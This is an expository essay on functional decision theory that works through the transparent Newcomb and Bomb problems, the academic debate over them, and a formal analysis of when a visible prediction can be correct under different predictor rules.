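# Functional decision theory in the transparent Newcomb and Bomb problems

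## The theories and the two problems

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should take, given her beliefs and desires. In older theories the agent chooses a physical act, whereas an agent who follows FDT regards herself as choosing the output of her own decision procedure. She therefore considers everything that depends on that output, including what other people have already done because they predicted it.

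Two thought experiments are particularly hard for FDT. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a follower of FDT leaves behind $1,000 that she can see and could take without losing anything. In Bomb, she takes a box that she knows will kill her, although she could have a safe one for $100. Both cases derive from Newcomb's problem, which causal and evidential decision theorists have disagreed about for decades.

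### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

All three theories share the idea that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and Yudkowsky and Soares simply use dollars as the unit. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent lists the states the world might be in, multiplies the utility of acting in each state by the probability of that state, and adds up the products. A free ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. In symbols:

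EU(a) = Σ P(s, supposing a) × u(a, s)

Here a is an act, s runs over the possible states, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. The words "supposing a" don't specify which other facts the agent should imagine changing when she imagines doing a. In most everyday choices, this ambiguity makes no difference because the act is connected only to the things it causes.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is a case where it does make a difference. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted that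 she would two-box. The agent knows all of this.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. The agent considers how each act would change its effects, holding everything else fixed. Her choice cannot affect what is already in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000p and two-boxing has 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so it usually leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000.

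An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that she had performed them, using ordinary conditional probabilities. Given that she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore one-boxes and usually gets $1,000,000.

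Newcomb's problem seems to favor EDT, but the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980, seems to count against it. In this problem, a lesion makes people fond of smoking and separately gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple follower of EDT refrains from smoking because refraining would be evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, so she gives up a pleasure without improving her health. A follower of CDT smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares want one rule under which an agent both one-boxes and smokes. They concede that the lesion story is badly confused and that evidential decision theorists have ways of escaping its conclusion. They still use it to distinguish a correlation that arises because a predictor reasons about how the agent will decide, as in Newcomb's problem, from one that involves no such reasoning, as with the lesion.

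### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to explain the contrast. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, and their designs may be completely different. Still, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, because both machines compute the same function on the same input. The relation between them is called subjunctive dependence, meaning that if that function had a different output, both displays would be different.

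If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are correlated but not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the number on the Paris display would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one.

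FDT uses subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causation. The agent thinks of her decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and has an act as its output. To evaluate an option, she supposes that the function outputs it. She then lets everything vary that depends subjunctively on that output, and holds the rest fixed. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compress this into a slogan, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", and write the three theories as three readings of the probability in the expected-utility formula:

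- EDT: P(s | a)
- CDT: P(s | do(Act = a))
- FDT: P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting one variable in a model by hand, then recalculating only the variables that depend on it. In the line for FDT, P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of which variables depend on which, including logical as well as causal dependencies.

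In Newcomb's problem the predictor has an accurate representation of how the agent reasons, so the agent and the representation are related like the two calculators. Box B is 99% likely to be full if her function outputs "one-box" and 99% likely to be empty if it outputs "two-box". The expected utilities of one-boxing and two-boxing are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she one-boxes. A follower of EDT gets the same figures, but whether the two theories agree depends on how the predictor works. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes, since her eye colour does not depend on what her decision procedure outputs.

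A fixed function can have only one output for a given input, just as 6288 + 1048 can only be 7336. An FDT agent whose function outputs "one-box" must therefore work out what would follow if the function output "two-box", even though it could not output that. Philosophers call this counterpossible reasoning, and no satisfactory general account of it exists. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this gap the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, and critics object that it leaves the theory's counterfactuals undefined.

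### Acts and policies

An agent often learns something before she has to choose. If she follows CDT or EDT, she updates by discarding the possibilities that her observation rules out, then compares her acts across those that remain. If she follows FDT, she treats the observation as an input to her decision function. She uses it to identify which output she is now choosing (for instance, "what I do on seeing a full box"), but still includes in her calculation the scenarios in which she would have seen something else.

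It is a short step from here to choosing a whole policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. Suppose she might see box B full or see it empty, and can one-box or two-box in either case. She then has four policies:

- one-box whatever she sees;
- two-box whatever she sees;
- one-box if box B is full and two-box if it is empty;
- two-box if box B is full and one-box if it is empty.

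The best policy can require an act that looks clearly worse than the alternative when the time comes to act. The usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if convinced that she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce payment but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she intends to pay. Being left to die is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying the $1,000 gains her nothing, so an agent who follows CDT or EDT keeps the money.

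If the driver misjudges 1% of payers and 1% of non-payers, an agent in the desert whose policy is to pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, for an expected loss of $10,990. An agent whose policy is to keep the money has a 99% chance of being left behind and losing $1,000,000, for an expected loss of $990,000.

The comparison from the desert uses prior expected utility, which is the expected utility of a policy computed before the agent observes anything. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced on the web forum LessWrong in 2009, is the version of these ideas that always uses it. The agent finds the policy with the highest prior expected utility and takes the action that policy assigns to what she has observed. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment* (2026) quotes a nearly equivalent definition from Demski and Garrabrant,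 in which the agent should do what her earlier self would have committed her to doing.

The boundary between UDT and FDT is loose. Yudkowsky and Soares name Dai among their forerunners. They write their equations over acts, but say in a footnote that they prefer to formulate the theory in terms of policies, and that the choice makes no difference to the cases in their paper. Other writers use "FDT" for the whole family of theories.

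### The transparent Newcomb problem

Yudkowsky and Soares take this variant from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. It has the same boxes, sums and predictor as Newcomb's problem, but box B is now transparent as well. Before she acts, the agent can therefore tell the predictor's forecast from the contents of the box, and can defy it.

In their statement of the problem, the predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives a looser version in which a demon fills the box for people it expects to one-box. Schwarz does not specify what those people would see when they chose.

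Suppose the agent sees $1,000,000 in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the three theories' recommendations as follows.

Under CDT she two-boxes, because the two boxes already contain a total of $1,001,000. Under EDT she also two-boxes. Her choice was evidence about the contents of box B in the original problem, but it no longer is, because she can now see them.

Under FDT she one-boxes, even though she is certain that box B is full. She considers what would happen if her decision procedure output "two-box" when she saw two full boxes. The predictor would very probably have foreseen this and left box B empty. If the procedure output "one-box" instead, box B would very probably be full. She prefers the second scenario, so she takes only box B and leaves the $1,000. If she had found box B empty, she would have taken both boxes, because in this version the predictor forecasts only what she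 would do on seeing box B full.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the ride in place of the $1,000,000 and the payment in place of box A. They find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes.

### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised the other case as a counterexample. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), an agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb. If she takes Left, the bomb will go off and she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

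A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict which box she would choose. If the simulated agent chose Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If the simulated agent chose Left, the predictor left that box empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. A note from the predictor tells the agent that the prediction was Right, so the bomb is in Left.

MacAskill adds that the agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life ahead of her. She will never meet another agent, and no one will have predicted any of her later actions. She therefore has no reputation to protect and no later dealings with predictors to prepare for.

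MacAskill writes that under CDT and EDT, the agent takes Right and pays the $100. Under FDT, she takes Left, even though she knows it will kill her. If her algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, so the predictor would have put no bomb in that box and she could have taken it for free.

MacAskill argues that this verdict conflicts with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. The agent in Bomb knows which box holds the bomb, that taking that box would kill her, and that taking the other would cost her $100.

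The wording of the Bomb case leaves room for argument, so *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment* includes a tighter version called Bomb*. In this version, the agent sees the bomb herself, without needing a note, and the prediction is explicitly about what she would do if she saw a bomb in Left. A few hours of cleaning up glitter replace the $100 fee.

### The debate since 2017

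Academic philosophers had proposed similar theories before FDT was named. Yudkowsky and Soares cite work by David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn, and in a 2022 post Schwarz groups FDT with Meacham's "cohesive expected utility theory" and a "disposition-based decision theory" by Fisher. The 2017 paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and met resistance from philosophers.

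Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended allowing a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of review. He published his report in 2018, saying he wanted to show why the theory struggled to gain support in academic philosophy. He called its recommendations "insane" in the transparent Newcomb problem and in a case where paying a blackmailer $1 would save you from ruin, but admitted that this was a weak objection because neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. As a referee, he objected to other things, including the paper's limited account of how to reason from a mathematical falsehood.

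MacAskill's critique followed in 2019. He wrote it at the suggestion of the researcher Carl Shulman, who hoped it would help explain why academic decision theorists and the LessWrong community disagreed so sharply. Besides presenting Bomb, MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies to the critique point by point.

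A leading philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, did publish a paper on the theory in 2020, by Levinstein and Soares. They argue from different cases. In one, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. She gets a letter from an honest and accurate predictor, who sends it only if either she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and will not pay. Followers of EDT pay, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites, while followers of CDT and FDT do not pay. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT still needs a worked-out theory of counterpossibles and of similarity between algorithms.

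The dispute resumed in June 2026, when the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He had already argued with Heighn, a defender of the theory, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. The new post mainly argues that FDT is too underspecified to recommend anything, and that the recommendations people attribute to it are wildly implausible, with Bomb as the main example. He first wrote that only one academic decision theorist, Levinstein, accepts the theory, then changed the number to zero after learning that Levinstein does not.

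Replies came within weeks. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends judging theories by "fair" problems, in which a predictor responds to what agents do and not to which theory they follow. In *Pragmatic FDT and Predictors as Game Theory*, Armstrong (2026) asked to be included in the count as one published academic. He proposed a variant of FDT that does not use counterpossibles, and compared the agent in Bomb to a company that has a policy of never paying ransom and is unlucky enough to be hacked anyway. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment* proposes a compromise in which followers of FDT could continue to take Left but stop claiming that doing so is rational, and instead describe it as honouring a commitment that was worth making in advance.

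## Checking whether a visible prediction can be correct

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent has the same evidence whatever the predictor predicted, so a predictor who knows her well enough only has to work out what she will do given that evidence. When the boxes are transparent, her evidence depends on the prediction, so it is no longer obvious that the predictor can predict her choice correctly.

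Whether a visible prediction can be correct depends on what the predictor is forecasting. On the loosest reading of the story, which fits Schwarz's wording, the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, and fills box B or leaves it empty accordingly.

### A test for each policy

On this reading, the forecast influences the act that it is about. The forecast settles the contents of box B, the agent's policy turns the contents into an act, and the forecast is correct only if it matches that act. Mathematicians use the term "fixed point" for a value that comes back unchanged from a loop like this. Let F be the predictor's filling rule, so that F(one-box) = full and F(two-box) = empty, and let π be the agent's policy, so that π(full) is what she does on seeing a full box. A forecast x is correct when

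π(F(x)) = x

The predictor can make only two forecasts, so it is easy to try both. One policy is to two-box whatever the agent sees. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills box B, the agent takes both boxes, and the forecast is wrong. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves box B empty, the agent takes both boxes, and the forecast is right. This policy therefore has one fixed point, at which box B is empty. The table gives the results for all four policies.

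| Policy | Her act after a forecast of one-boxing (box B full) | Her act after a forecast of two-boxing (box B empty) | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever she sees | One-box (forecast right) | One-box (forecast wrong) | One, with box B full |
| Two-box whatever she sees | Two-box (forecast wrong) | Two-box (forecast right) | One, with box B empty |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | One-box (forecast right) | Two-box (forecast right) | Two |
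| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Two-box (forecast wrong) | One-box (forecast wrong) | None |

An agent follows the contrary policy if she two-boxes when box B is full and one-boxes when it is empty. She always does the opposite of what the predictor visibly forecast, so no such forecast can be correct. Even a predictor that understood her completely would have to either fill the box or leave it empty, and its forecast would be wrong either way. The same check applies to Bomb, where a note makes the forecast visible.

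An agent diagonalises against a prediction of its own behaviour when it responds to the prediction by making it false. The term comes from mathematical logic, and the standard proof that no program can decide whether any given program halts uses the same method. For any supposed halting-checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the result is "halts" and halts if the result is "does not halt".

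An agent doesn't need a very strong motive to follow the contrary policy. When box B is full, two-boxing defies the forecast and pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Defying the forecast costs money only when box B is empty, because the agent must then one-box and give up $1,000. An agent who decides after looking and would give up more than $1,000 to prove the predictor wrong will therefore follow the contrary policy.

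### Why an error rate does not help

Newcomb problems usually allow the predictor some error, but that allowance doesn't cover contrary agents. This predictor is wrong about a contrary agent every time, which is inconsistent with an error rate of, say, 1%.

Nor does it help the predictor to randomise. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to fill box B. The agent does not see the coin, but she sees the box, and she falsifies the forecast however the coin landed. More generally, let q be the probability that the predictor fills the box, a the probability that the agent one-boxes on seeing it full, and b the probability that she one-boxes on seeing it empty. The forecast is correct if the box is full and she one-boxes, or if it is empty and she two-boxes:

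P(correct) = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

This is a weighted average of a and 1 − b, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two for any q. For the contrary agent, both are 0. For an agent who decides by tossing her own coin whatever she sees, both are 0.5, so the predictor is right half the time. The predictor can reach 99% accuracy only if the agent one-boxes at least 99% of the time when the box is full, or two-boxes at least 99% of the time when it is empty.

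A stated error rate therefore depends partly on who is playing. If ten players in a thousand are contrary and the predictor is right about all the others, it will have been right in 99% of games. But a contrary player who used that 99% in her own expected-utility calculation would be making a mistake, since the predictor's accuracy for players like her is 0%.

A small error rate does solve a different problem, which the post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* raises about Parfit's hitchhiker. If the driver is infallible, asking what an agent who never pays should do in the city is contradictory, because the driver would never have taken her there. The question makes sense if the driver instead draws a random number from 1 to 10,000 and predicts perfectly unless the number is 1, in which case she gets a lift whether or not she would pay. The occasional error only has to get her to the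 city, since a correct forecast of her behaviour already exists, whereas none exists for a contrary agent.

### Can a person always defy a prediction?

Philosophers were arguing about contrary agents before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called such a person a "contrapredictive", someone who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about choosing the option best on its merits. If she has n options and picks one at random, a predictor who guesses will be right one time in n. If she can find out the prediction, she can falsify it every time.

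Scriven described an experiment he could perform on himself to answer the objection that a predictor who knew everything about her would know which way she would go, and she would have to go that way. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an omniscient predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, Scriven will have defied every guess, and there is only one chance in 1,024 that none of them matched the omniscient predictor's announcement. He admitted that the experiment was hardly necessary, since it is easy to train a person to respond to "You will do A" by doing B.

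Scriven's main claim was that some choices are unpredictable even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret. He imagined that the contrary person has all the predictor's data, and enough time and computing power to work out what follows from them. If the data implied that she would choose a certain option, she could work this out and choose a different one, which would make the prediction false. Scriven concluded that the data must yield either a false prediction or none.

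Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that Scriven's argument assumes the predictor and the avoider (their word for the contrary person) can both do enough computing to finish their calculations. They saw no reason to believe this. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, including her calculations, and she has to reproduce the predictor's calculations in turn, so how much computing each needs depends on how much the other does. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and cannot defy it. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any predictor there could be an avoider it cannot predict, but not that there could be one avoider whom no predictor could predict.

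This is a good objection to Scriven's bolder claim, but it doesn't affect the transparent boxes, because an agent who can see the forecast does not have to calculate it. Lewis and Richardson did not dispute that an avoider who hears the prediction will act against it. They also argued that the predictor can't solve this by working out its prediction and then reversing it, because the avoider will act against the final prediction however many times the predictor reverses it.

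Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses a simple machine to make an argument that does not depend on human psychology. The machine has a red light and a green light. It flashes green whenever someone feeds it the prediction "red", and red whenever someone feeds it "green". It is easy to build and can be completely deterministic. Ismael argues that more information, time or computing power will not help a predictor that has to reveal its prediction to the machine, because the machine acts after the prediction arrives.

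A story that pairs such a machine with a predictor who is never wrong can be consistent only if something breaks down. Ismael compares this with the time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather and slips on a banana peel. A story about a contrary agent and an infallible predictor would likewise need an accident, such as the agent misreading the contents of box B.

Philosophers disagree about whether the puzzle shows anything about determinism. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that it doesn't, and that it only illustrates the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. That fact is enough to cause a problem here, because the predictor reveals its prediction by filling box B or leaving it empty, which gives a contrary agent the information she needs to prove it wrong.

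The contradiction arises only for the contrary policy, so it would be going too far to conclude that the whole problem is incoherent. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, draws that conclusion about the original problem with the opaque box. He imagines an agent who resolves, "I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts." Since the demon predicts whatever she chooses, she is resolving to choose the opposite of whatever she chooses, which has the same structure as the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). But she can't carry out her resolution if she can neither see nor work out the prediction. Slezak's argument therefore suits the transparent problem better, because there she can see the prediction.

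### Forecasts that allow for people's reactions

Economists and pollsters face a similar difficulty when they publish forecasts, since people may react to a forecast in ways that make it false. Two papers showed in 1954 that a published forecast can still be correct, one by Herbert Simon on election polls and a more general one by Grunberg and Modigliani, *The Predictability of Social Events*. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises Grunberg and Modigliani's model as p = R(P), where P is the public forecast, p is the actual outcome, and R describes how the outcome responds to the forecast. A forecast P* is correct if R(P*) = P*, which is the same condition as the one for the boxes. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct forecast exists if the quantities are bounded and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never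 makes the outcome jump.

For a single percentage, a graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the vote share that a pollster announces, and the vertical axis is the share that the candidate then receives. The forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. The curve must start on or above the diagonal, because nobody can receive less than 0%, and end on or below it, because nobody can receive more than 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

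Suppose a candidate's supporters become complacent when the polls are good, so that the candidate receives 75% minus a quarter of the announced share. If the pollster announces 70%, the candidate gets 57.5% and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 60% would be correct, because the candidate would then get 60%.

The result has limits even in economics. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

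It doesn't help with the contrary agent, because her response to the prediction is discontinuous. The predictor could instead post a percentage chance that she will one-box. Scriven thought that statistical forecasts were as easy to falsify as any others, because a person who is predicted to choose from a certain group of options r% of the time can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time. But this response is continuous, and a forecast of 50% would come true. To falsify every possible percentage, the agent needs a discontinuous response, such as never one-boxing if the figure is above 50% and always one-boxing otherwise.

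Scriven made this point about elections, as an objection to Simon. Suppose that 55% of voters support a candidate, but 10% of all voters will desert him if a pollster forecasts that he will win. He gets 45% if the pollster forecasts a win and 55% if the pollster forecasts a loss or a tie, so every forecast is wrong. If only 2% of all voters would desert him, a forecast of 53% would be correct.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor cannot announce a percentage. It may have a finely graded opinion about the agent, but it can only fill the box or leave it empty. In this respect, a single person is harder to forecast than a crowd. Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam. In Palacio-Vera's model, a correct public forecast is possible for a group with many hermits,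 provided that a correct private one is. Some drivers can take the road while others stay away, so the forecaster can announce the proportion, but an agent in front of two boxes can only do one thing.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can always match outcomes on average, even when the probability of the event jumps as the forecast changes. But he also shows that such forecasts may be of little use. In his example, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure is right on average, but the event then has about a 50% chance of happening, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their average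 squared error is about 0.25, whereas a forecast of 0% or 100% would have had an error of only 0.01.

With the boxes, too, the predictor's forecasts can match an agent's choices on average even though every forecast is wrong. If the predictor fills box B for a contrary agent in half of their games, it forecasts one-boxing half the time. She also one-boxes half the time, but only in the games where it forecast two-boxing.

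### When two forecasts would both be correct

A different difficulty arises if the agent's policy is to one-box when box B is full and two-box when it is empty, because either prediction would be correct. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, she finds a full box, one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. If it forecasts two-boxing, she finds an empty box, two-boxes and gets $1,000.

Bank runs work the same way. If all depositors expect a run, they withdraw their money and cause one, and if none of them expects a run, there isn't one. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and notes that a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public forecast about a group of trackers even when no correct private one is possible. Likewise, before the predictor chooses between the two forecasts, there is no fact about what the agent will do for it to discover, because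 its choice decides what she does.

This is a defect in a decision problem, because the agent needs an expected utility for each policy. Let r be the probability that the predictor fills box B when both forecasts would be correct. The policy is then worth

1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r) = 1,000 + 999,000r

This could be anything from $1,000 to $1,000,000. The predictor can be accurate at any value of r, so the agent cannot evaluate the policy unless she knows how the predictor breaks ties.

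### Adding a rule for the contrary agent

Part of FDT's verdict still holds on the loose reading. An agent who always one-boxes gets $1,000,000 if the predictor is right about her, because the only correct prediction is that she will one-box. No other policy guarantees her that sum. Followers of CDT and EDT two-box whatever they see, so a predictor that is right about them leaves box B empty and they get $1,000.

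An FDT agent choosing between policies has to compare all four, but the contrary policy has no payoff until someone specifies what the predictor does when no forecast can be right. One simple rule is that the predictor leaves box B empty in that case. The contrary agent then sees that box B is empty, takes only that box, and gets nothing.

| Policy | Contents of box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever she sees | Full | $1,000,000 |
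| Two-box whatever she sees | Empty | $1,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | Full or empty, as the predictor chooses | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Empty, by the added rule | $0 |

Under this rule, no policy does better than always one-boxing. One-boxing only if the box is full does equally well if the predictor always breaks ties by filling the box, and worse otherwise.

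If the predictor followed the opposite rule and filled box B whenever no prediction could be correct, FDT's recommendation would change to the contrary policy. An agent following that policy would see that box B was full, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, the largest sum available.

The predictor could also follow an intermediate rule and fill the box for contrary agents, whom it cannot predict, with probability q. Their policy is then worth $1,001,000q, or $500,500 if the predictor tosses a fair coin. Always one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, so it remains the best policy unless q exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The loose version of the story allows a predictor with such a high q, but one would have to add that assumption deliberately.

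The loose reading also changes what FDT recommends when box B is empty. An agent who always one-boxes would take the empty box and leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor is always right, she never has to do this. But if she planned to two-box on seeing an empty box, a forecast of two-boxing would also be correct, and the predictor could leave her with $1,000. If it chose between the two correct forecasts by tossing a coin, this plan would reduce her expected payoff from $1,000,000 to $500,500.

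In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor makes a conditional prediction, which concerns only what the agent would do if she saw the box full. Planning to two-box if she sees it empty therefore costs her nothing.

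## Making the prediction about a hypothetical case

Yudkowsky and Soares use Gary Drescher's rule that the predictor fills box B if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The rule specifies in advance which situation the predictor considers, which avoids a circular dependence between the prediction and the agent's choice.

### Asking about the full box

With π standing for the agent's policy, as before, a correct forecast x on the loose reading had to satisfy π(F(x)) = x. Under Drescher's rule it has to satisfy

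x = π(full)

The forecast now appears on only one side of the equation, so the predictor just has to work out which act the policy assigns to a full box. Every policy assigns exactly one, so there is exactly one correct forecast for each agent, including the contrary agent.

The contrary agent two-boxes when box B is full. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. She sees the empty box, takes it alone to be contrary, and gets $0. The predictor was still right that she would two-box if she saw a full box, and her choice when the box is empty can't change that.

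The agent could prove the predictor wrong only by two-boxing when she sees a full box. But if she would do that, a competent predictor knows it and leaves the box empty.

The rule also removes the ambiguity about the agent who one-boxes if box B is full and two-boxes if it is empty. The predictor has to fill the box for her, because leaving it empty would mean predicting that she would two-box on seeing a full box, which is false. Her two-boxing on seeing the empty box would not make that prediction correct.

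Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model uses separate variables for what the agent's decision function outputs on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. The prediction depends only on the full-box output. It determines whether the agent sees a full or an empty box, and therefore which output controls her body. So when an FDT agent in front of a full box imagines two-boxing, she imagines a world in which she would probably see an empty box and her full-box output would not control her body.

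Drescher's rule makes the predictor's track record harder to check. An observer can test a prediction only when box B is full, because an agent who sees an empty box never shows what she would have done with a full one. An observer who compared the box's contents with the agent's choice would wrongly count the prediction about the contrary agent as an error.

An agent who tosses a coin on seeing a full box has no single act for the predictor to work out. *How to formalize predictors* considers three things a predictor might know about such an agent: her exact odds, how her coin will land, or a sample, which is an act drawn at random with her odds. The post favors the sample. To know how the coin will land, the predictor would have to forecast both the agent and the coin. If the predictor knows her exact odds, she can be left with no best policy. For example, if the predictor fills the box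 unless she is certain to two-box, she does better by two-boxing 99% of the time than 98%, and better still at 99.9%, but loses the $1,000,000 at 100%.

With a sample, she gains nothing by randomising. Suppose she one-boxes with probability p on seeing a full box and always two-boxes on seeing an empty one. The sample leads the predictor to fill the box with probability p, so her expected payoff is

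p × (1,001,000 − 1,000p) + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000p − 1,000p²

Her expected payoff rises with p, the probability that she one-boxes when she sees a full box, and reaches $1,000,000 at p = 1. Deciding by a fair coin would give her only $500,750. She can sometimes fool the predictor, because its sample may be "one-box" when her own toss tells her to two-box, but this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter.

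### Asking about the empty box, or about both

The predictor could avoid the loop equally well by considering what the agent would do if she saw that box B was empty. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* works through several such arrangements, treating each as a set of simulations that the predictor runs before deciding whether to fill the box. The table gives the contents of box B and the agent's payoff under three rules. When the predictor considers both cases, it fills the box only if the agent would one-box in both.

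| Policy | Predictor asks about the full box | Predictor asks about the empty box | Predictor asks about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever she sees | Full, $1,000,000 | Full, $1,000,000 | Full, $1,000,000 |
| Two-box whatever she sees | Empty, $1,000 | Empty, $1,000 | Empty, $1,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | Full, $1,000,000 | Empty, $1,000 | Empty, $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Empty, $0 | Full, $1,001,000 | Empty, $0 |

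If the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing box B empty, the contrary policy is best. The predictor foresees that she would one-box in that case, so it fills the box. The agent then sees $1,000,000 in box B, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. The prediction is correct, since she would have one-boxed if box B had been empty.

FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes when both are full, just as CDT and EDT do. The predictor's choice didn't depend on how the agent responds to a full box, so she has no reason to leave the $1,000. FDT's odd recommendation is now to leave the $1,000 and get nothing if the other box is empty. Her willingness to do this gets her the full box, and if the predictor is accurate, she never has to act on it. Followers of CDT and EDT lack that willingness, so they still get only $1,000.

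FDT therefore does not always one-box when the boxes are transparent. It does so if the predictor fills the box based on what the agent would do on seeing it full, or requires one-boxing whether the box is full or empty. If we know only that the predictor "fills the box for one-boxers", we can't determine what FDT would choose. Watching other people play would help only if some of them let their choice depend on what they see, because under all three rules people who always one-box find the box full and people who always two-box find it empty.

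An agent who doesn't know the predictor's rule can sensibly choose always to one-box, since that pays $1,000,000 under every rule in the table. The contrary policy is better only if she is more than about 99.9% sure that the predictor considers what she would do if she saw the box empty.

If the predictor asks about both cases, the problem must also specify what it does when the answers differ. The table assumes that it leaves the box empty, which *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* regards as the more natural default. If the predictor filled the box whenever either answer was "one-box", the contrary agent would again get $1,001,000 and FDT would again recommend her policy. The post also suggests that the predictor could empty box A as well when the answers differ, so that the agent would see a third arrangement and get nothing whatever she did.

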